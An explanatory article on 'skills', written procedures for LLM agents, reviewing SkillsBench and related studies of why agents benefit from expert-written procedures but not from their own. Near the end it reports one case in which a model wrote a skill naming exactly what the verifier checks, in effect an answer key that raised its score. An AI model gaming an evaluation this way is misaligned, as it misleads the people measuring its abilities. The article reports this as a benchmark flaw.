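# Why language models use written procedures better than they write them

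## What are written procedures for language models?

A language model works as an agent when it runs inside a harness, software that gives it a task, lets it run commands and open files, and returns the results to it until it finishes. These agents repair code, fill in spreadsheets and analyse data. On specialised work they often fail because they lack know-how that a practitioner takes for granted, such as which tool suits the data or which error to expect. A written procedure supplies that know-how as text, without changing the model. It lists steps, tools, parameters, checks and exceptions for a class of tasks, and the agent reads it while working.

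A person or a model can write a procedure. In *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on 87 specialised tasks, procedures written by experts raised the share of successful attempts by 16.6 percentage points on average, while procedures that three of the agents wrote for themselves lowered it. It is not obvious why agents benefit from procedures when they cannot write them well. Studies that appear to disagree about this have often given the writing model different information or measured success differently, so the terms need careful definition.

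### Knowing how and knowing that

Psychologists separate knowledge of facts from knowledge of how to act. In ACT-R, John Anderson's theory of cognition, declarative memory holds facts and episodes, and procedural memory holds rules that pair a condition with an action. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, applies the distinction to agents and treats stored procedures as an agent's procedural memory. Similarly, Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, from the manual for its Claude models, tells users to move a passage from their standing notes to a separate file once it has become "a procedure rather than a fact".

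One example of a fact is that a certain thermometer reports -99.9 when its sensor fails. The matching procedure is to delete such readings before averaging, and to suspect the sensor if there are many of them. Facts and procedures are hard to separate in practice, since this procedure is no use to anyone who doesn't know the fact. Li and colleagues admit that their own definition doesn't draw a sharp line either. For their benchmark, they count a text as a skill (the current name for a packaged procedure) if it gives how-to guidance, applies to a class of problems rather than one instance, has a fixed structure, and consists of ordinary files that a user can move between harnesses. This excludes worked examples in a prompt, passages that a search system retrieves, and manuals that describe what a tool can do.

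Jiang and colleagues also distinguish skills from tools, plans and memories. A tool is a single operation, such as a web search. A plan lasts for one session, and a stored memory records what happened. A skill may call tools, and a plan may call skills, but the skill persists as an account of how to act. A skill can hold only what someone has managed to put into words, so it leaves out the many things people know how to do but cannot describe.

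### From stored experience to skill files

Agents saved their own procedures before anyone standardised a format. *Reflexion* (2023) describes an agent that combines three models. One acts, another scores the result, and a third turns the attempt and its score into a written lesson, which goes into long-term memory for the next trial. The agent in *Voyager* (2023) used GPT-4 to explore the game Minecraft and stored what worked as executable code. It corrected its programs using the game's responses, error messages and its own checks, and it could later reuse the stored code for new tasks in a new Minecraft world. Both agents based their procedures on the outcomes of their attempts as well as their general knowledge.

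Anthropic introduced the present format with a different author in mind, a person who knows the job. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which introduced the format on 16 October, compares writing a skill to preparing "an onboarding guide for a new hire". Anthropic also hoped that agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own, and it already advised users to have Claude record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill.

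Anthropic published the format as an open standard that December. According to its *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the standard by the time the company handed it to a foundation in October 2026, with 1 million skills published and nearly 280 million installations. Other counts are higher. Li and colleagues found 2.01 million skills in a survey in spring 2026, after finding about 37,000 that January. *GitSkills* (2026) counted 3,797,117 skill files in public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, in July. About half were copies, because developers reuse skills by copying folders, and 1,877,981 had distinct contents.

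It is harder to establish how many of these files were written by models. *EvoSkill* (2026), a paper on automatic skill writing, describes skills as mostly written by people. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 138,133 public files and found explicit marks of AI generation in 14.4% of them. That is a lower bound, since many generated files carry no mark.

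### What a skill file contains

A skill is a folder that contains a file named SKILL.md. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the file must open with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates, but 59.9% of the 767,430 skill folders that Li and colleagues could copy and measure contained only one file. The median SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads).

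The following skill is invented. It tells an agent how to audit the temperature records of laboratory freezers.

```
---
name: freezer-log-audit
description: Finds warm periods in temperature logs from laboratory
  freezers. Use when a task involves freezer logs, cold storage or
  samples that may have thawed.
---

Steps
1. Load the log with scripts/load_log.py, which reads both date
   formats our loggers export.
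2. Delete every reading of -99.9, the sensor's error code.
3. Convert all times to UTC, then sort.
4. Report a warm period when readings stay above -70 °C for more
   than 15 minutes. Shorter rises come from opening the door.
5. Write the start, end and highest temperature of each period to
   warm_periods.csv.

Check
If error codes exceed 2% of the readings, stop and report a faulty
sensor.

Exception
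Freezers set to -20 °C have other limits. See references/limits.md.
```

At the start of a session, the harness shows the agent only the name and description of each skill, which take up roughly 100 tokens per skill. It holds back the rest because an agent may have hundreds of skills installed, and everything the agent reads takes up room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work from at one time. If a user then asks which samples may have thawed last month, and the model matches the request to the skill's description, it opens SKILL.md. The full instructions then enter the context window; the Agent Skills specification recommends keeping them under 5,000 tokens. At step 1 the agent runs the script, and only the script's output enters the context window, not its code. The agent opens the file of limits only if it finds a freezer set to -20 °C. Anthropic calls this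 progressive disclosure.

Many things can go wrong before the content of a procedure matters. The model chooses a skill by comparing the request with a description of a sentence or two, and no compiler checks the choice. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, cites "Handles releases" as an example of a description that gives a model nothing to match. A better description would state the operation, drafting release notes from recent changes, and when to use it. Zhang and colleagues found that 52.3% of the public files they examined had no guidance on when to use the skill. Even after opening a skill, a model may skip an instruction in it.

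An agent can therefore fail even when its folder contains a sound procedure. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that its agent invoked about 88% of the available skills even when humans had written them. Some experiments avoid this problem by skipping the selection step. For two of its three benchmarks, *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put the entire skill into the prompt with the question. A poor result in that setup is better evidence about the skill's text than about whether an agent would have found it.

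### Three conditions and two effects

To measure what a procedure is worth, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. A verifier, a program that inspects the finished work, returns pass or fail for each attempt. Since an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, it has to attempt each one repeatedly. In their main comparison Li and colleagues average three attempts per task and then average over the tasks. A full comparison has three conditions, each with its own pass rate:

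- r_A, the pass rate with no skill
- r_B, the pass rate with an expert-written skill
- r_C, the pass rate with a model-written skill

"Expert-written" here includes skills that people selected and checked but did not write. These skills are better than those a user would find at random. On a 12-point quality scale, the skills in SkillsBench average 10.1 and those in public circulation average 6.2.

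In the model-written condition, an author model writes the procedure and a solver model later works from it. The two may be the same model, but it matters whether they share a session. In the February 2026 version of SkillsBench, the agent wrote its procedure and then attempted the task in the same session. In the current version, the author writes the skill in one session, and the solver starts a new session with the finished files but not the reasoning behind them. This design comes closer to testing the text by itself.

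Both effects start from the same baseline:

effect of the expert-written skill = r_B − r_A

effect of the model-written skill = r_C − r_A

The asymmetry is the gap between them:

(r_B − r_A) − (r_C − r_A) = r_B − r_C

The gap alone can mislead because the baseline cancels out. If an expert's skill adds 20 points and a model's adds 5, the gap is 15 points. It is also 15 if the expert's skill adds 10 and the model's takes away 5. In the first case the model's skill helps less than the expert's, but in the second the agent would do better without it.

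Percentage points also hide how much room for improvement an agent had, since one that already passes 90% of its tasks cannot gain 20 points. Li and colleagues therefore report normalized gain as well, a measure from research on physics teaching:

g = (with − without) / (1 − without)

The denominator is the share of attempts that failed without the skill, so g is the fraction of the possible improvement that the skill produced. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, passed 43.0% of attempts without skills and 61.2% with expert-written ones, a gain of 18.2 points. It had failed 57.0% of attempts without skills, so g = 0.182 / 0.570 = 0.319, or 31.9%. GPT-5.5 in the open-source harness OpenHands rose from 51.5% to 67.3%. Its gain was smaller in points, at 15.8, but its normalized gain was slightly larger, at 32.6%, because it had failed fewer attempts without skills.

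The measure can obscure the size of a change. A rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 10% to 55% both give g = 0.5, as Li and colleagues point out, although the second is a far bigger change in what the agent can do. A 10-point fall gives g = −1 from a starting score of 90%, but about −0.11 from 10%. When a skill does harm, the change in percentage points is therefore easier to interpret.

Zhong and colleagues use a different ratio, easily confused with g. It is the share of the expert-written skill's improvement that a model-written skill achieves, (r_C − r_A) / (r_B − r_A), so the upper reference point is the result with the expert's skill rather than a perfect score. Their baseline is also low by design, because they included a task only if their agent, without a skill, passed at most half of ten attempts at each version of it. This leaves more room for any skill to help than easier tasks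 would.

### What the author has to go on

The pass rate r_C also depends on what the model could consult when it wrote the skill, which is where studies differ most. The finding that models write poor skills when given only a topic is therefore consistent with the finding that agents improve their skills through repeated testing. Most of the research falls into four cases, ordered here from the least information to the most.

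Guo and colleagues gave each model a one-sentence topic and a target length and had it write ten skills without seeing the expert's version. The ten samples show what the model always writes about the topic and what it never mentions. They call this the model's prior for the skill.

In the current SkillsBench design, the model writing the skill reads the task's instructions and may look around the environment in which the solver will work, but it is told not to solve the task. It also has Anthropic's own skill on how to write skills. It can find out which files exist and what form the output must take, but not whether its advice works. In the similar one-shot method of Zhong and colleagues, the model gets the task instructions and one example, and writes the skill in a single pass.

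In what Zhong and colleagues call self feedback, a model writes a skill, tries the task with it, reviews the record of the attempt and revises the skill. Nobody tells the model whether the attempt passed. The record will show a crash or a missing file, but it probably won't show that a plausible number is wrong.

A skill's author can draw on graded attempts and outside documents. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through about 40 training tasks per round, and a verifier labelled each attempt a success or a failure. Depending on the condition, the skill's author saw the successes, the failures or both, and proposed at most four edits. The new version replaced the old one only if the score on a separate set of validation tasks did not fall. Outside knowledge can also come from a teacher. Zhong and colleagues let the skill's author question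 a model that had access to the human-written skill and could give directions without revealing it.

A model can receive an existing document to improve without any grades. In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues gave the model an expert's finished skill and had it improve the text thirty times, with no task, no run and no judgement of the result. The model started from a better document than a model given only a topic or a task description would have, but it had no evidence of how the document performed.

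## How much do expert-written procedures help?

The gain of 16.6 percentage points in SkillsBench is an average over 87 tasks and 18 pairings of a model with a harness. That is a large gain for a few pages of text, but researchers studying the instruction files that programmers keep in code repositories, which are similar to skills, have mostly found little or no gain. The results differ partly because each group chose its tasks and texts differently, so the SkillsBench result is hard to interpret without knowing how the benchmark was built.

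### Tasks and skills in SkillsBench

Li and colleagues kept 87 of the 400 tasks submitted by 142 contributors. Each task has a written instruction, a sealed software environment with the data files, a verifier, and a reference solution that must pass the verifier to show that the task is solvable. Contributors wrote the instructions by hand, and reviewers screened them for machine-written text. Contributors also estimated how long a specialist would need without AI, and reviewers checked the estimates, which were at least an hour for 81 of the tasks and over four hours for 28.

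To keep answers out of the skills, Li and colleagues barred task-specific filenames, constants, command sequences and expected outputs, and used an automated audit to search each submission for them. The task instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice and open them unprompted. Reviewers also ran tasks with and without their skills on several agents, and rejected those where the skills made no measurable difference.

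Each of the 18 configurations attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 4,698 attempts in each condition. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them.

### Where the gains fall

Every configuration improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai. An agent's starting pass rate is a poor predictor of its gain. Without skills, GPT-5.5 in Codex (OpenAI's harness) passed 46.8% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands passed 45.7%, but GPT-5.5 gained 19.7 points and Opus 4.8 only 8.4. The gain also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands.

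The differences between fields are just as wide:

| Field | Gain (pp) | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
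| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills add most where a model's training data has few examples of the procedure, and least in fields such as programming, which training data already covers well. The ordering of the fields fits this explanation but doesn't test it, and two of the top three fields contain only five and seven tasks.

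The ten tasks that improved most account for nearly half of the total improvement. They gained 67 points on average, while the other 77 gained about 10. On nine of those ten, agents without the skill passed fewer than 6% of attempts. Skills seem to help most when an agent fails almost every time because it lacks something specific.

### A worked example: estimating floods

One of the ten is flood-risk-analysis. The agent receives streamflow records from the US Geological Survey (USGS) and has to identify the stations at risk of flooding, which requires estimating return periods. A 100-year flood, for example, is the flow that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. Few stations have records long enough to show such a flow directly, so hydrologists fit a probability distribution to the largest flow of each year and use its tail to estimate the rare values. The answer depends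 on which distribution they fit.

Without the skill, agents set simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and 1 attempt in 54 passed (1.9%). The author of the skill had specified the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the standard USGS method, together with the exact function calls in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, and the meaning of their parameters. The method takes the logarithm of each yearly peak and computes the mean m, the standard deviation s and the skew of those logarithms. The flow Q with a return period of T years follows from

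log Q = m + K · s

where K is a factor that depends on T and on the skew.

Suppose a station has m = 3.0 and s = 0.3 in base-10 logarithms (the numbers are invented). An analyst who ignores skew uses K = 2.33 for the 100-year flood and gets about 5,000 cubic feet per second. If the skew is actually 1, K should be 3.02 and the estimate about 8,100. The analyst would wrongly count the station as safe if the river overflows there at 6,000. An agent that ignores skew can therefore fail the task even if its code is clean and its arithmetic is correct.

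With the skill, 37 of the 54 attempts passed (68.5%). The method is standard in hydrology, so it very probably appeared in the models' training data. The skill added the instruction to use it on this kind of data and a way to run it correctly.

### Number and length of skills

Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked the tasks by the total length of their skill files. The shortest quarter gained 19.0 points and the next quarter gained 21.5. Tasks between the median and the 95th percentile gained 14.5, and those above that gained 0.7.

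Li and colleagues conclude that focused guidance works better than exhaustive documentation, but their data support this only weakly. Each task has one fixed set of skills, so the comparison is between different tasks. They did not shorten a long skill to see whether the same task went better. A task that calls for four skills may also be harder to help with. The group with the longest skills, which gives the most striking figure, has only five tasks.

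### When expert skills do harm

On 13 of the 87 tasks the pass rate was lower with skills. The drops are small. The largest, 7.4 points, amounts to four attempts out of 54, and a difference of that size can easily arise by chance. The records of what the agents did are more informative than the scores, and Li and colleagues found three recurring patterns in them:

- A skill prescribes a heavy method where a light one would do. In adaptive-cruise-control, an elaborate optimisation workflow crowded out a simpler route to a valid answer.
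- A generic recipe displaces a better approach that the agent would have taken unaided, as in exam-block-sequencing.
- A skill commits the agent to a fragile tool or format that it cannot debug. This happened in suricata-custom-exfil, a network security task.

In all these cases, the skill's author described one correct procedure but did not say when it does not apply or what to do if it fails. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with skills distilled from agents' earlier runs, which failed when they relied on brittle assumptions or did not suit the context.

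In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for failures caused by skills. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from SkillsBench and from SWE-Skills-Bench, a similar benchmark for software engineering, and added public skills on matching topics. They attributed a failure to a skill if the agent failed with that skill but passed the same task with no skill or with a different one. Of the 125 failures they confirmed, only 2 involved a skill whose description misled the agent about when to apply it. In 82, the skill was on topic, but the agent got a required element wrong or left it out. For example, one task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, but the agent using the skill didn't convert the ratio to a percentage, so its values were 100 times too small.

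They also found 182 cases in which the agent passed but used far more tokens or time than it needed, most often because the skill led it into extra work such as repeated testing. These counts show how skills do harm, but not how often, because Dong and colleagues give no overall failure rate. Only 38 of the 125 failures come from comparing a skill with no skill. In the other 87, the agent did better with a different skill, and it might also have failed with no skill.

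### Is 16.6 points too high?

The average gain is probably higher than a typical skill would produce on a typical specialised task. The reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no difference, which removed zeros from the average. They also asked contributors for tasks that are significantly easier with the skill, so tasks on which skills do harm are probably scarcer in the benchmark than in ordinary use. Li and colleagues therefore measured the gain on tasks where someone had already seen a skill help.

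Li and colleagues also used only skills from the top quarter of those in circulation, so a user who installs an average one should expect a smaller benefit. This selection matters less when comparing expert-written skills with model-written ones, because that comparison is about what a competent expert can contribute.

The skills may also be tailored to the benchmark's tasks. *SkillsBench Review*, an undated critique of the benchmark's first release, found that every skill file it examined came from the same person as the task. One script for comparing hedge fund holdings named the same two quarters of 2025 as its task. These findings are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' statement that contributors wrote the skills independently of the benchmark, and with their rules against task-specific constants. The hedge fund task is still in the current version, where its pass rate rises from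 zero to 68.5% with the skill. If other skills are tailored in this way, the average overstates how much reusable advice helps.

The critics add that a user has to find the right skill, while SkillsBench always supplies it. Having to find the skill may reduce performance less than they assume. When Jiang and colleagues enlarged the pool of available skills from 5 to 100, the share of skills agents used that were correct fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. But the agents' success on the tasks stayed stable, perhaps because related skills can partly substitute for the right one.

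The effect of reading a procedure is probably larger than the 16.6-point average, which includes many attempts in which the agent never read the procedure. Agents opened a task's own skill in 46.4% to 99.2% of attempts, depending on the configuration.

It is harder to tell whether the missing control makes the measured benefit too high or too low. A skill adds text as well as a procedure, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the additional text and that they had no condition with irrelevant text of the same length. The procedure itself contributes less than 16.6 points if any plausible instructions make an agent work more carefully, and more if extra text distracts the agent. The concentration of the gains suggests that much of the improvement comes from the procedures' content. Greater care alone is unlikely to take agents from 1 success to 37 on a task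 that depends on the choice of one distribution.

### Instruction files in code repositories

Programmers give coding agents standing instructions in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, often called a context file. It typically describes how the code is organised, which commands build and test it, and which conventions to follow. Unlike a skill, it covers all work in a repository rather than one class of tasks.

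*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on two sets of programming tasks. The first set had 300 tasks from well-known repositories without context files, and the agents' models wrote files for them. The second had 138 tasks from 12 less-known repositories whose developers had written their own files, so the agents could be tested with no file, a model-written file or the developers' file. Compared with no file, model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points on the second. None of these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.21 for the developer-written files). The gap of about 4 points between the developers' files and the models' files was significant (p = 0.038).

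Model-written files increased the cost of a task by 20% and 23% on the two sets, and developer-written ones increased it by about 19%. The agents paid attention to the files, using the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, but the overviews did not lead them any sooner to the files that needed changing.

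In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested two agents with no context file, with the file in every prompt, and with the information in a set of documents to consult when needed. Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its attempts under the three conditions, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. Claude Code had only 15 tasks and Codex 17, so the experiment would often have missed even a 30-point effect and is weak evidence for or against a gain the size of SkillsBench's.

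Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and found that the agents had usually understood the repository but built the wrong thing. In one case the agent retried after a login token expired, but the task required refreshing the token before it expired. No fact in the context file would have prevented that mistake. The files could still change how an agent worked. One file warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt with that file in the prompt, compared with 3.7 times without it.

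### Random rules and curated rules

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to running the control that SkillsBench lacks. They collected 679 files of rules for coding agents from GitHub and tested several selections on Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The test used 58 bug-repair tasks that the agent had solved in one or two of three trial runs, so rules could help or hurt. The agent passed 50.0% of the tasks without rules, and 63.8% with either a hand-picked set of best practices or three files drawn at random. It passed 58.6% with rules meant for other kinds of programming and 56.9% with a popular set whose sentences had been shuffled.

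Zhang and colleagues infer that merely having instructions makes the agent work more carefully, and that their content matters much less. If so, almost any text about programming could produce a gain nearly as large as the one in SkillsBench.

The evidence for this is weak. The agent attempted each task once per condition, and no set of rules differed significantly from the baseline. The argument rests on all seven sets beating it, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. But all seven use the same single run without rules, so one unlucky run would make every set look good. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the average pass rate without rules was 60.3%. Against that figure, the random and curated sets gain 3.5 points, one set ties, and the other four score lower. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* also reports that removing one rule, "do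 not refactor unrelated code", from a set of 18 lowered the pass rate by 20 points. This fits poorly with the idea that content hardly matters, although the drop was the largest in 18 such tests and may be partly luck.

Another experiment found no benefit from public rule files. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), agents passed 49.8% of tasks with the files and 50.2% without them, and they wrote longer code with the files.

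### What would reconcile the results

The best-supported explanation is that a context file mostly repeats what a coding agent could learn by reading the repository, including its documentation and tests. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting all other documentation. Model-written files then raised the success rate by 2.7 points and did better than the developers' files. The flood task is different because an agent cannot tell from streamflow records which distribution hydrologists fit to them.

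The field of work explains only part of the gap. The gain for software engineering in SkillsBench, 11.6 points, is below the benchmark's average but well above the 2.4 points from developer-written context files. Selection could account for much of the remainder, since the SkillsBench reviewers kept a software task only if skills made a difference to it, while Gloaguen and colleagues chose tasks because they could be tested. SWE-Skills-Bench supports this reading. It uses skill files rather than context files, and Dong and colleagues still report a limited average improvement, with many skills that add nothing. The skill format alone therefore does not produce large gains.

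How the text reaches the agent mainly affects how much the agent has to read and do. *Cortex* (2026) explains that Claude Code loads a context file at the start of every session, whereas a skill takes effect only if the agent decides to open it. A context file therefore adds text, and often work, even to tasks it doesn't help with.

A direct test would run the same agents with expert skills, with context files, and with irrelevant text of equal length, on tasks chosen before anyone knew whether skills help with them. If redundancy is the main explanation, skills should keep their advantage on tasks where the agent cannot find the method in its surroundings and lose most of it on other tasks. If instructions help mainly by making agents careful, irrelevant text should help nearly as much as skills on both kinds of task.

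## Do models benefit from procedures they write for themselves?

On average, models gain little or nothing from a procedure if they write it before attempting the task and get no evidence of how well it works. This is somewhat surprising, because the expert's skill for the flood task worked by naming a standard method that the models had very probably read about in training. If a model could write that skill itself, a hydrologist wouldn't have to write it.

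Li and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, an agent wrote guidance and then continued with the task. In the second, the writing and the solving took place in separate sessions. The models' results were much worse in the second test, but much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers ran it.

### Writing and solving in one session

For the first release of SkillsBench, in February 2026, Li and colleagues added a request to the end of each task's instructions. They asked the agent to identify the domain knowledge, software interfaces or techniques the task needed, write one to five short skill documents, save them in an empty folder, and then solve the task using the documents as reference. They ran this test on four Claude models in Claude Code and on GPT-5.2 in Codex. They could not run it in Gemini CLI, Google's harness, because Gemini CLI opens skills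 through a separate command.

An agent that writes its own procedure gets no new information. It has the same instructions, files and model as an agent without skills, so writing the procedure can help only if it makes the model recall or organise something it would otherwise have left out.

Across 84 tasks, the average pass rate of these five configurations fell from 22.3% without skills to 21.0% with skills the models wrote themselves, a loss of 1.3 points. With expert-written skills, it was 38.8%. The release also gives an overall average of 24.3% without skills, but that figure includes two Gemini models that never wrote any, so comparing it with 21.0% would make the loss look like 3.3 points.

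The results ranged from a gain of 1.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to a loss of 5.6 points for GPT-5.2. Each configuration made 252 attempts in this condition, so chance could easily produce a change of a point or two. GPT-5.2's loss is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from only one configuration.

Li and colleagues saw two problems in the records of these attempts. Some agents recognised that a task needed specialist knowledge but wrote only vague advice, such as to use pandas, a Python library for handling tables, without saying which functions to call. On manufacturing and finance tasks, agents often didn't notice that they needed specialist knowledge and used general methods. An agent that doesn't notice this need won't write down the Log-Pearson distribution, even if it could explain it when asked.

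Agents that wrote their own skills also had to use some of their limited rounds and context on writing, while agents given an expert's skill did not. Each agent had 10, 30 or 50 rounds to finish, depending on the task's difficulty, and its context window held only 8,000 tokens, with the oldest turns dropped first. Five documents of the usual length for a public skill would take up about 6,000 of those tokens. Li and colleagues did give the model-written condition one advantage: they retried some of its crashed runs up to three times, which they never did in the other conditions.

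Li and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably write the procedural knowledge that they benefit from using. The experiment supports the narrower claim that telling an agent to write guidance first does not help when the agent has few rounds and little room. Writing the guidance could have helped slightly but used up enough rounds and room to cancel out the benefit.

### Writing in one session, solving in another

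Li and colleagues ran the two-session test on three configurations. The table sets both tests side by side.

| Test | Configuration | No skill | Own skill | Change (pp) | Change with expert skill (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 32.0% | +1.4 | +13.9 |
| One session | Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0 | +16.7 |
| One session | Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 21.6% | −0.4 | +23.3 |
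| One session | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 15.2% | −2.1 | +14.5 |
| One session | Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 25.0% | −5.6 | +14.1 |
| Two sessions | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | −8.1 | +18.2 |
| Two sessions | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | −11.3 | +19.7 |
| Two sessions | Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | −11.5 | +24.8 |

The models, the set of tasks and the procedure all changed between the two tests, so the results don't show that newer models write worse skills than older ones.

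The models had one advantage over the experts in the second test. They could write for the exact problem that the solver would face, whereas the rules of SkillsBench bar experts from putting task-specific details in their skills.

Li and colleagues also had skills written differently in different harnesses. In Claude Code, the agent wrote a new skill for every attempt, and the solver then started work in the same sandbox, the sealed environment that holds the task's files. In Codex and Gemini CLI, the model wrote its skills once per task and all three attempts reused them, so a single bad skill could spoil all three.

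Claude Code also ran at its maximum effort setting in this test, but at the "high" setting for its attempts without skills. Extra effort would normally raise a score, so this difference is unlikely to explain the fall. Some results are also missing. Claude Code and Codex each have scores for 258 of 261 attempts, and Gemini CLI has scores for 253 of 261. Counting the missing attempts as failures lowers the pass rate by at most 1.1 points for Claude Code and Codex and 3.1 points for Gemini CLI.

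### Twelve attempts in detail

To find out why the model-written skills did so badly, Li and colleagues read the records of twelve attempts. They chose tasks with extreme gaps between conditions, mainly ones that agents passed with the expert's skill and failed with their own. A sample like this can show what kinds of things go wrong but not how often.

Most often, the solver never opened the skill. In the Codex and Gemini group, 10 of 12 records contain no sign that the agent listed, read or mentioned it. The counts do not quite add up, because Li and colleagues also give twelve as the total for the whole audit, which includes Claude Code. The skill's content had nothing to do with whether these agents passed or failed. Gemini CLI's records omit tool output, so for that harness Li and colleagues had to infer from the agent's behaviour that it had not read the skill.

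In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes kept the agent from getting to the task. For example, the threejs-to-obj task asks the agent to convert a 3D model to another file format. While preparing its skill, the agent produced a correct file and checked it, but put it in a temporary folder because its instructions said not to solve the task. The record ends before the agent finished saving the skill. Claude Code passes this task both with no skill and with the expert's skill, so we can't infer anything from the failure about what the model knew.

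Some solvers did use the skill and repeated its mistakes. In 3d-scan-calc, the agent must calculate the mass of a 3D-printed part from an STL file, a format that stores a shape as coordinates without recording their unit. The model wrote in its skill, as a "critical gotcha", that the coordinates were in millimetres, and built the conversion into a script. A cubic centimetre contains 1,000 cubic millimetres, so mistaking centimetres for millimetres makes the calculated mass 1,000 times too small. Two solvers ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by this factor, although every other step was correct.

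This is a weaker example of model error than it first appears, because millimetres are the usual unit in 3D printing, and ten days after these runs the benchmark's verifier changed to accept the millimetre reading too. The expert's skill warns the agent not to assume millimetres, which is good advice for this file but may not be for most others. This advice fits the complaint in *SkillsBench Review* that some of the expert skills are too closely tailored to their tasks.

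In a second case, radar-vital-signs, the failure is more clearly due to the text of the model's skill. The expert's skill checks its result in several ways, including autocorrelation, which finds a repeating rhythm by comparing a signal with delayed copies of itself. The model's skill omits this check and supplies a single script, whose limits on plausible values are too loose to catch the script's own implausible output.

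The audit also covers the clearest success for a model-written skill. On fix-visual-stability, a task about repairing a web app, Claude Code passed with its own skill and failed with the expert's. But the agent had written its skill in the environment where it would be graded. The skill names that app's faulty components, lists every page element that the verifier inspects, and gives an order for the fixes. Li and colleagues describe it as an answer key. Their leakage checks would presumably have rejected an expert's skill with the same contents. Such successes raise the score of the model-written condition, so reusable advice from the models may help even less than the table suggests.

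### How much of the loss comes from the text?

Li and colleagues say that the loss mixes the effects of the skills' content and the test's set-up, but they do not say how much comes from each. Rough arithmetic shows that the content cannot easily account for the whole loss.

A skill that nobody opens should leave the pass rate where it was. Unopened skills can explain why agents failed to gain anything, but not why they lost more than 11 points. Suppose the audited share held across the whole benchmark, so that solvers opened their skill in 2 attempts out of 12. Suppose also that every one of those attempts failed, and that without the skill they would have passed at the usual rate. The loss would then be:

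Codex: 2/12 × 46.8 = 7.8 points

Gemini CLI: 2/12 × 36.0 = 6.0 points

The measured losses are 11.3 and 11.5 points. Missing results could add at most 1.1 and 3.1 points, which still leaves 2.4 points of each loss unexplained. This scenario is already extreme, because some of the agents that read their skill would surely have passed. Either solvers opened their skills much more often than in the twelve audited attempts, or something other than the text lowered the scores. This rough calculation can't be done for Claude Code, because nobody has counted how often writing the skill used up the attempt.

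A cleaner estimate needs a test in which agents do read what they wrote. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested agents on twelve kinds of investment management task, such as choosing a portfolio, checking it against a client's rules, and judging the quality of a company's earnings. The agent had to write one to three skill documents, load them, and then answer. It loaded the documents in 97.7% of cases.

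Scores run from 0 to 100 and allow partial credit. Eight models averaged 36.6 without skills and 37.1 with skills they wrote themselves, a gain of 0.5 points with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to +1.1. These figures leave out a ninth model, Phi-4, which scored zero under every condition. With expert-written packages, the average was 52.8. As in the one-session test, writing skills took extra work. Out of 12 turns for both the writing and the task, the agents used an average of 9.3 when they wrote skills and 7.5 when they did not. They also used 64% more tokens when they wrote skills.

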